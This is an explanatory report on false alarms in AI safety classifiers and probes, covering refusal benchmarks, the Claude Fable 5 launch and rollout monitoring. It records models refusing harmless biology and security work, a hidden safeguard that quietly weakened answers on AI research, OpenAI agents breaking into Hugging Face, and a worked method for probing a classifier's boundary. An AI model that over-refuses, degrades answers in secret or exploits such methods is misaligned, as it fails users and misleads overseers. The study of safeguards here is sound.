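Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. But these words, together with claims of authorisation, predicted refusals only slightly better than chance because, judging by the published rates, only about 5% of the prompts contained such words. A classifier using a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning predicted refusals better, with an AUROC of 0.827. A company therefore couldn't solve the problem by removing a few terms from a blocklist.

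The models refused 21.8% of defenders' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that riskier tasks were not the only reason for the difference. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, which may explain the effect. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack-related words and a claim of authorisation, but its other figures imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

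Newer models have the same difficulty. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks involving vulnerable software. Each task had three parts: explaining the flaw, writing a small demonstration that it exists, and writing a working attack. The researchers treated the explanation as safe and the attack as risky. Three security experts judged how much work an attacker would still have to do after seeing each demonstration.

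Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two answered some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. None of the seven reliably refused risky requests while also reliably helping defenders.

Some caution about demonstrations is reasonable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a working attack in 15 of 27 tasks, and in 26 of 27 when the researchers gave it a demonstration from the most dangerous category. Refusing to provide such a demonstration can therefore withhold something useful to an attacker, even when the person asking is a defender.

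Pairs of experts gave a demonstration the same score on the four-point scale only 52.5% of the time, and 17.6% of the time they disagreed about whether it was safe or risky. Whether refusing a borderline request counts as a false alarm can therefore depend on who labelled the test. A classifier trained on one expert's labels would look inaccurate when tested against another's, even with a better probe design.

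### Refusals in biology

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence measured refusals of protein-design requests. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task, one for a harmless human protein, one for a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one for a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. They sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models.

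| Model | Harmless proteins refused | Most dangerous proteins refused | Clearly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

The last column comes from a separate set of 15 prompts in which the user openly asks for help causing harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost all of these but few requests about harmless proteins, so a product can have a low rate of wrongful refusals and still have safeguards. The middle column is harder to judge. Its prompts describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a lab might do to develop an antidote.

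Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, the refusal rate for harmless proteins rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The rate for the most dangerous proteins was already 100%, so on this test the change gave biologists more refusals with no measurable gain against the most dangerous requests. It may have blocked other attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

The rate of false refusals also varied by task. For harmless proteins, the four Claude models tested together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design enzymes. They refused all 60 requests to make harmless proteins more stable, though these came from only three prompts.

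Weidener and colleagues think their results reflect the whole system through which users reach Claude, including any filters, and not just the model. Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited safety policy, and the clearly harmful prompts triggered a content filter outside the model. Changing the general instructions moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. These results are consistent with a separate classifier but do not show whether it used a probe.

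An assistant could refuse 76.6% of harmless protein-design requests and still have an overall flag rate of 0.05%. If one request in 10,000 were of this kind, those refusals would add less than 0.008 percentage points to the total. The two figures describe different products, but the arithmetic shows that a safeguard can have a low average flag rate and still make an assistant almost useless to one profession.

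False alarms can also hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. A laboratory using Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 for screening would get no result for many of the sequences it most needed to check.

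### What users do after a wrongful refusal

Most research on users' reactions comes from other sensitive subjects. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of mental-health conversations, people whose messages a model had wrongly judged risky said they felt frustrated, insulted and watched, and wanted a chance to explain what they meant. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal, users either escalate or stop interacting. Biologists and security staff may react differently, since they are usually trying to finish a task rather than looking for support.

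Explaining a refused question doesn't necessarily help a legitimate user, as the results on authorisation show. Rewording it can help, but trying several versions looks much like an attacker searching for a gap. Flags on the same person are therefore unlikely to be independent, and one false alarm may lead to more. Users have complained about refusals by Claude Fable 5, and some companies now offer verified-access programmes for specialists.

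Automated work is more fragile than work done by a person. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a question or do the job by hand, while an agent responding to an intrusion may fail unnoticed and leave the system exposed. Weidener and colleagues make a similar point about protein design, where one refusal can stop a whole chain of steps. If 0.05% of requests were flagged, an agent that makes 600 requests for one job would have a 26% chance of at least one flag, even if the job's subject were no more sensitive than average.

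Users can also switch to another model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Attackers who are refused can also switch to an open-weight model. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* rarely refused anything, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Refusing a cyber request that such models handle well may only inconvenience an attacker, so many false alarms are harder to justify for those requests.

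## What happens to the user when a safeguard fires?

When a classifier's score passes the threshold, the developer's choice of response determines how much a false alarm harms the user. A biologist who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model is harmed far less than one who loses their account. The response also affects security, because attackers can learn from it which requests get through. The entries in this table are inferred from how each response works, not measured.

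| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer, though the user can reword the question | This wording set off the classifier |
| Paused chat | No answer, and the user has to start a new conversation | The same, but each attempt takes longer |
| Visible fallback to a weaker model | A weaker answer | The same as from a refusal |
| Silent degradation | A worse answer and no explanation | Nothing directly, so the attacker has to judge the quality of the answer |
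| Logging for review | Less privacy | Nothing at the time |
| Account action | Loss of the whole service, including for unrelated work | The company has noticed something, but not necessarily which request |

Logging alone does not stop a harmful answer, and closing the user's account prevents only later ones. Both measures are more useful against someone who spreads an attack over many requests that each look harmless.

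### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used several of these responses together when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted partners because of the model's hacking ability. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

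In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised a visible fallback for all of these subjects except frontier AI development. Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer the flagged request, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms.

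Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that the cyber safeguard includes a probe. The safeguard is a cascade modelled on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and the probe screens all traffic. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

The evidence for biology is less clear because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's biology classifiers only as smaller automated systems. They may or may not include a probe, so the false alarms on biology questions can't be counted as evidence about probes.

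The response to a flag also depends on how the customer reaches the model. According to the revised system card (Anthropic, 2026), the web, desktop and mobile apps switch to Opus automatically and tell the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can write code to retry with another model, or turn on automatic fallback. An unattended program with neither retry code nor fallback would stop at the first flag.

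Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. This estimate is not comparable with the earlier probe cascade's 0.05% flag rate, which was measured per request and covered only CBRN weapons.

### What the fallback model can still do

A visible fallback sends a flagged request to another model, so it is safe only if that model can't do much harm with the request. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 using an automated attacker built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker tried to get each model to complete a set of short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns per attempt. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and on 57% with Opus 4.8 under Opus 4.8's normal safeguards.

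Requests that Fable's classifiers flag therefore go to a model that is much easier to misuse. Anthropic accepts this because Opus 4.8 is far weaker at hacking. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 without safeguards. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to block the most dangerous chemical and biological requests on all its recent frontier models, so falling back to Opus does not bypass it.

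The fallback model also changes over time. By August, flagged biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Each upgrade gives more help to users flagged by mistake, but also to those the classifier flagged correctly.

A flag can come late in a long task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, Fable's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. An attacker would have had the stronger model's help until then. A legitimate developer flagged then would have to finish the task with a weaker model.

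### Documented false alarms

Complaints began within hours of Claude Fable 5's launch. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, who wrote that Fable refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, also a security specialist, thought the safeguard was reacting to keywords. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but acknowledged that the guardrails were somewhat too reactive at launch.

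IlSoftware.it reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the system switched to the weaker model when the writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

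These cases do not disprove the 5% estimate, because an average can hide a much higher rate for specialists.

Suiche's keyword theory only partly fits the test results. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the guarded model to write ransomware and found that the classifiers reacted to the broader pattern of an attack as well as to risky words. A classifier can recognise a disguised attack and still overreact to the vocabulary of an ordinary security question. Another tester, ALICE, found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests that could serve either attack or defence.

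According to IlSoftware.it, some observers suspected that the system also considered earlier conversations and the user's profile. According to the system card, the second-stage cyber classifier judges a conversation, so earlier messages in the same chat could affect the result. The card's description of the safeguard does not include a user profile.

### False alarms by design

Many of the flags came from the classifier working as intended. Anthropic later explained that it sets its cyber classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

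The margin exists because attackers rarely get past all of a classifier's blocking at once. If a classifier blocks only requests to build a working attack, a trick that shifts its boundary slightly would let some of those requests through. If it also blocks harmless debugging questions that look a little like hacking, the same trick might let through only those questions.

In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable sooner. "What is protein?" is a biology question, so the classifier may have been doing what Anthropic had trained it to do. Anthropic had to change its definition of what to block before a more accurate probe could help.

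Anthropic calls these cases false positives, which is reasonable from the user's point of view. But an engineer who measured the classifier against its original instructions might have counted many of them as correct. A low false positive rate in a company's internal test is therefore weak evidence of what users will experience, unless the company also publishes its labeling rules for the test.

### The hidden safeguard

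The strongest protests were about a restriction that users would not have been able to see. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic wrote that Fable would give less effective help with frontier language model development. It gave the examples of systems for the first stage of training, spreading training over many machines, and designing AI chips.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable would keep answering these requests itself, with no notice to the user, while the system weakened its answers in one of three ways:

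- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors change the model's activations. The system adds a fixed list of numbers v to an activation x, giving x + c · v, where c sets the strength of the push. A probe, by contrast, only reads activations.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the system could use for selected requests.

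The passage describes what the system would do to a request but not how it would select the request, so it does not show that a probe was involved.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The earlier probe cascade, a different safeguard, had a flag rate of 0.05%.

The estimate implies that the measure would heavily affect a few customers. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the degraded answers, the measure would affect 30% of their requests. Organisations that build AI models probably send more traffic than average, so the percentage of their requests affected would be lower, but still far above the 0.03% across all traffic.

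### Protest and reversal

Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the measure "secret sabotage". Others pointed out that academics could no longer trust their tests of the model, since a poor result might reflect the hidden safeguard.

Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It revised the system card on 11 June.

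Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The revised card still justifies it on the grounds that Fable could speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. The spokesperson gave Fortune another reason, that foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own chips and erode an American advantage. Anthropic also pointed out that its terms of service already prohibit using Claude to build competing models.

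### Why Anthropic hid it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that attackers can test a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company thought it could aim a hidden safeguard at a narrower set of requests, release it quickly and cause very few false alarms.

Visible fallback notices help an attacker find what the classifier lets through. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and the classifier allows every version up to some point and blocks the rest. The attacker tests the middle version. A fallback notice means the boundary is in the first half, and a normal answer means it is in the second. Each test halves the versions left to check, so ten tests are enough to find the most harmful version that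 gets through (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

Without a notice, the attacker has to judge after each test whether the answer is worse than it should be. The quality of a language model's answers varies anyway, so one test may not be enough to tell. If each judgement were right 80% of the time, the attacker would get ten judgements all right only about 11% of the time, and would have to repeat the tests to be more certain.

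A developer can respond to this kind of search by moving the boundary further from the truly harmful requests. The most harmful version that gets through is then less useful to the attacker, but more harmless requests trigger the safeguard. This is how Anthropic's argument links visibility to false alarms.

The security tests support the first half of the argument. Whenever the safeguard blocked Anthropic's automated attacker, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. UK AISI got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours of receiving access to the visible cyber safeguards. About two days later, its attack sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but never reliably for a complete long task.

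Visible safeguards can still be hard to break. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that only needs to know whether each input was blocked. It got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Its tests mostly used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's.

The public bug bounty, which also ran on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, is weaker evidence on this point. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. But they could not rewind a conversation after a block or automate attacks through the API, the two abilities that make a visible verdict most useful.

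### The critics' case

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the objection most fully in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but accepted them, and thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user, which he called misaligned. He also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did soon afterwards.

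Lambert suspected that the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that if the aim is to slow AI self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access. Anthropic's policy did the reverse, so the company could keep advancing while others fell behind.

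Showing users a notice addresses the complaint about deception, but not the one about who may use the model for AI research. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions. Lambert wrote that the change dealt with a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

Secrecy also works least well against the rivals it was meant to hinder. A large AI company can run the same engineering task many times on Fable and on other models and compare the results, which a university group with a small budget is less able to do. Once Anthropic had announced the measure, well-funded competitors had a good reason to run that comparison.

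Hiding a safeguard also makes its errors harder to correct. Users noticed the visible false alarms immediately, and at least one of them had stopped within a day or so. When the safeguard is hidden, a researcher who gets a bad answer has no flag to report, and outsiders can't test the claim that false alarms are rare. The customer would presumably also have paid Fable's full price, about twice Opus's, for the weakened answer.

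If, as Anthropic argued, a visible safeguard needs time to become robust, then the visible replacement, which appeared within days, was probably either easier to evade or broader than the hidden version. In the revised card, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first for all its new classifiers and would improve their precision later. The section no longer includes an estimate of the share of traffic affected by the frontier-development safeguard, so readers can't tell whether false alarms increased when the notice was added.

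### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

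The suspension concerned the safeguards, but not the hidden one or the false alarms. According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

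If that account is right, the researchers had reached something within the safety margin that was never very dangerous. A wide margin makes such events more likely to cause alarm, because when a company blocks more harmless requests, harmless answers will more often count as breaches of its safeguards. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

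Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers therefore got more fallbacks to protect against a technique that, according to Anthropic, exposed only routine defensive work.

### Fewer fallbacks in biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research.

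The effect on total fallbacks depends on what share came from biology. If biology accounted for half and nothing else changed, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by 42.5%. The extra coding flags after the suspension would offset some of that reduction.

The gains were also uneven. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork should see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors should get more help with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so specialists are still affected most.

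### Verified access

Since anyone can claim to be authorised in a prompt, a verification programme checks the person or organisation outside the conversation.

Suppose 1% of the requests in some sensitive category come from attackers. A programme admits 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers, and both groups send requests at the same rate as before. The attackers' share among verified users is then:

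(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06%

The developer can therefore relax the safeguards for verified users with much less risk. But one legitimate user in five is still subject to the ordinary classifier, and these users probably include students and independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them.

Anthropic has announced several routes:

| Programme | Intended users | What changes |
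|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Vetted partners that defend critical software | Access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted |
| Cyber Verification Program | People doing security work that Fable blocks, including dual-use work | Access to Opus 4.8 for that work |
| Biology trusted access, as planned at launch | A small number of researchers from life science organisations | Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber ones |
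| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

Of the two cyber programmes, verification lets security professionals do sensitive work with Opus 4.8, while Glasswing gives its partners the much stronger Mythos 5. A verified penetration tester outside Glasswing therefore still loses access to the best model when a false alarm fires on Fable.

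OpenAI also reroutes cyber requests that its systems flag, and offers verified users fewer interruptions through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. When the programme began in February 2026, individuals could apply by verifying their identity. It is easier to join than Glasswing, which Anthropic reserves for selected organisations, so it can reach more independent defenders. It also depends more on identity checks to keep attackers out.

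### Appeals

Appealing a single fallback is of little use because the user has usually moved on before anyone could review the appeal. A standing exemption or a better classifier helps more. Anthropic's August post asks users to keep sending feedback on the safeguards, and the company can look for false alarms in the traffic it keeps for 30 days. To find misuse that the safeguards miss, it has set up a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks.

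Appeals matter much more when a company closes an account, since the user also loses work unrelated to the flagged request. A fair review needs the original conversation as well as the classifier's score, because the same words can come from an attacker or a defender. Under a 30-day retention period, a user who waits two months to appeal may find that the company has already deleted the conversation that would have cleared them.

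## How is a probe released and watched after launch?

A developer can release a probe in stages to catch many faults before users have to appeal a refusal. It tests the probe offline, runs it on live traffic without acting on the results, turns it on for a small share of users, and then turns it on for everyone. Anthropic has published results from the first two stages, and the safeguards on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show what can go wrong in the later ones.

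### Offline tests

Developers first set the thresholds on collected examples. For the cascade that Anthropic built before it added a probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first-stage threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. They set the second-stage threshold on harmless data, so that the second classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone.

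Refusal rates on live traffic can be quite different from those in offline tests. Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers and its single exchange classifier all had a 0.1% target on WildChat. In production, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, so the offline test overestimated refusals by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. A product with more chemists among its users than WildChat had could instead refuse more often than the test predicts.

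Offline tests are more realistic when they include real traffic. The ordinary prompts that Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini include user traffic with personal information removed, along with capability tests and synthetic prompts written for other purposes. But recorded traffic becomes out of date as soon as the company adds a feature that people use in a new way.

### A month of live traffic without enforcement

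Anthropic ran a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The flag rate was 0.05% and the escalation rate was about 5.5%.

The company can use the escalation rate to work out how many servers the larger classifier needs. At a rate of 5.5%, that classifier checks 55,000 of every million exchanges, and it needs spare capacity for busy hours.

A large product can measure its overall flag rate in much less than a month. For a small rate p measured on N independent requests, the standard error is about:

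√(p / N)

A million requests would produce about 500 flags, with a margin of error of about 9%. The flag rate takes longer to measure for smaller groups. Ten thousand requests in one language would produce about five flags, and if that language's true rate were twice the average, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer.

The month chosen for a test can also affect the results. Anthropic's test included the end-of-year holidays, when many universities and laboratories close, so it may have contained fewer questions from scientists than usual.

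A shadow test can't measure how people respond to a refusal. Suppose everyone whose request the system flags rewords it and tries again, and each new attempt has a 60% chance of another flag. Each original flag then leads to 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 2.5 flags in total, so a flag rate of 0.05% in the shadow test becomes about 0.125% after launch. A shadow test can also overestimate the flag rate, because conversations that enforcement might have ended continue after their first flag, and later messages on the same subject can add more.

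Attackers don't react to a shadow test, because they never see a block. Anthropic used its paid tests to study how attackers react to blocks, but after launch attackers can keep trying for as long as they like.

### From a few users to everyone

The developer can enforce the probe's verdicts on a small share of users first. In a hypothetical product with 100 million requests a day, 1% of users would send about a million. A flag rate of 0.05% would produce 500 flags a day, or about 21 an hour. If a fault raised the rate tenfold, the developer would see about 17 flags in five minutes instead of the usual one or two, and could switch the probe off before it affected the other 99% of users.

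The developer needs to choose the trial group by account. If it chose at random for every request, an attacker whose request was checked by the new probe could resend it and might avoid the probe. Attackers can also open several accounts, so the old safeguard has to stay on for everyone outside the trial.

A company can also stage a release by product. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that paid ChatGPT users got the model first, while the company held back full API access, which would have let people automate it at scale. Holding back full API access limits the harm a missed attack can do in the first weeks. However, the early flag rates then come from app users and may be a poor guide to API traffic.

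Rollback conditions are easier to agree on before launch than during a fault. A developer could roll back the probe if the flag rate stays above twice its rate in shadow mode for half an hour, if it jumps in one language, or if answers start to arrive late. The developer also has to decide what happens when the larger classifier can't keep up with escalations. It can delay the waiting exchanges, refuse them or let them through, but if it lets them through, an attacker may try to overload the system.

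Conditions like these mostly catch false alarms, because missed attacks take far longer to find. Rolling back also restores the old version's known weaknesses. If those are serious, the developer may do better to keep the new probe and raise its threshold until a fix is ready.

### What can a developer measure without labels?

Live requests aren't labeled as harmful or harmless, so the company can't calculate the system's error rates directly. The flag rate is a very poor substitute for the detection rate. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious and the system flags 0.05% of all requests. If the share of malicious requests the system catches fell from 90% to 45%, the flag rate would fall only to 0.04955%.

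Flag and escalation rates are more useful when the company breaks them down by product, language and model version. The table gives some likely explanations for changes in these rates, inferred from how a cascade works.

| Change | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| More escalations, same number of flags | A new kind of harmless traffic, such as long documents from a new feature |
| Same number of escalations, more flags | A change to the larger classifier, or more real attacks |
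| Fewer of both after a model update | The probe no longer fits the model |
| A jump in one language | A translation problem in the training data, or a local event such as an exam |
| A jump in one account | A specialist at work, or an attacker testing the safeguard |

Flag counts can also jump by chance. If a group made 100,000 requests a day and averaged 50 flags, an alert set at 72 flags a day would go off by chance about once in 490 days. Someone watching 50 such groups would get a false alert about every ten days. Real counts vary more than this because one user can cause many flags.

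The company can also check whether the probe's scores have drifted. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides scores into bands and compares the share in each band with an earlier period:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the current share of scores in band i and bᵢ is the earlier share. Analysts often treat a value above 0.25 as a large change. But if the share of scores in the highest band doubles from 0.05% to 0.10% while the other shares barely move, the index rises by only 0.0005 × ln 2, or about 0.00035, even though the number of refusals may have doubled. A safeguard therefore needs separate alerts for scores near the thresholds.

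Another signal is how often the two stages disagree. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, fewer than 1% of escalations would have ended in a refusal. A sudden change in that share would suggest that the traffic or one of the classifiers had changed.

The larger classifier normally never checks the exchanges that the probe clears, so it can't catch the probe's misses. A developer could send it a random 1% of those exchanges and treat any it flags as possible misses. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, Anthropic's cascade takes about 0.055 units. The extra checks would add 0.945 × 0.01, or about 0.0095 units, which is 17% more compute than the cascade alone. They would not detect attacks that fool both classifiers.

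User reports are useful mainly for false alarms, since nobody who has just obtained instructions for a weapon will report it.

### How many missed attacks does random sampling find?

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the safeguard misses 20% of those. Missed attacks then make up about one request in 50,000. If reviewers read n random requests that the system let through, the chance that they find at least one missed attack is:

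1 − (1 − 0.00002)ⁿ

Reviewers who read 10,000 requests have about an 18% chance of finding at least one attack. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 150,000. At two minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for about 31 people. Even then, they might find only one or two attacks, far too few to tell whether the miss rate has doubled.

Reviewers can find more missed attacks by focusing on suspicious exchanges. Suppose 70% of the missed attacks are in the 5.45% of traffic that the probe escalated and the larger classifier cleared. About one in 3,900 of those exchanges would then be a missed attack, and a sample of 10,000 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. The other 30% of missed attacks got low scores from the probe and would never appear in this sample, so the developer still needs some random checks. When it combines the two samples, it has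 to weight each exchange according to how likely it was to be chosen. Otherwise, the suspicious exchanges would make attacks look far more common than they are.

### Limits on reading and keeping conversations

Reviewers read private conversations, which may contain medical details or a company's source code. Removing personal information protects users but can remove the evidence a reviewer needs. In a request to scan a website for security flaws, the site's name and the user's employer may be the only signs that the user is testing their own system.

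Retention rules limit how far back a company can look. If a government agency reports an attacker's methods 45 days after the attack, a company with a 30-day limit, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, can no longer read the original requests or test a newer probe on them. Reviewers may have saved some requests earlier, but only those the company already suspected.

A company could delete the text and keep the scores, the model version and the final decision for longer. These records are enough to study drift, but they don't show whether a flag was correct, and a new probe can't score deleted text. If the company kept the activations instead, they would need similar protection because they carry much of the conversation's meaning, and after an update they would belong to a model no longer in use.

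### Why each model update needs a new check

A probe's weights w are fixed, but further training changes the model, so the same text produces a different activation. If the activation changes from x to x + δ, the probe's logit changes by w · δ.

The earlier three-number example had an activation of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and a score of about 0.73. If an update changes the activation for the same request to 0.4, −1.2 and 1.5, the logit falls from 1 to 0.05 and the score to about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe would flag the request before the update and miss it afterwards.

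If a model update changes the length of the activation, the old probe can't run, so the fault is obvious. If the length stays the same, the old probe still produces scores, which may look normal even if they are wrong. Smaller changes can also shift activations, including a new system prompt or a switch to lower-precision numbers on the server.

In Anthropic's cascade, a bad probe score also affects the final decision. The probe's logit has a weight of 0.55, so an update that lowers the probe's logit by 2 lowers the combined logit by 1.1, even when the larger classifier is right.

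There is little evidence on how well a probe trained on one version of a model works on the next. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did their offline experiments with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads activations from Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tested the production system again with paid attackers and live traffic, but neither set of results measures transfer between versions. Researchers are trying to make probes portable with relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples, but a developer would still have to test the transferred probe on the new model.

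Retraining takes fairly little work because the text and its labels can be reused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that using more than about a quarter of their training exchanges did not improve the probe. They used scores from a classifier built on Sonnet 4 as labels, though the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well. After a model update, the developer can run the saved text through the new model, train a new probe and set a new threshold. For an output probe, the developer also needs some answers written by the new model, since their style may differ from that of the saved answers.

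Matching the old flag rate is not enough, because the new probe may flag different requests. Suppose the old and new probes each flag 500 of the same million requests, but only 300 are flagged by both. The new probe then flags 200 requests that the old one let through and lets through 200 that the old one flagged. At two minutes each, one reviewer can read all 400 in less than two working days, which makes this one of the most efficient checks available.

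The link between probe and model also complicates a rollback. The developer can't restore the previous probe without also restoring the previous model, unless it has checked that the old probe works with the current model. An external classifier could check all traffic in an emergency, but in Anthropic's case this would take about 18 times as much computing as the cascade, and the company would need to have the servers ready.

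### Finding and fixing missed attacks

Bug bounties find misses more efficiently than random sampling because every participant is trying to cause one. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's probe cascade. If one live request in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about two billion requests to see as many attacks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the UK and US government institutes also tested versions of the system.

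Paid testers work on the questions a company gives them, but real attackers may want something else. Threat-intelligence reports, which describe the methods of known attackers, can partly make up for this. The developer can search the traffic it still has for similar requests and check how the probe scored them.

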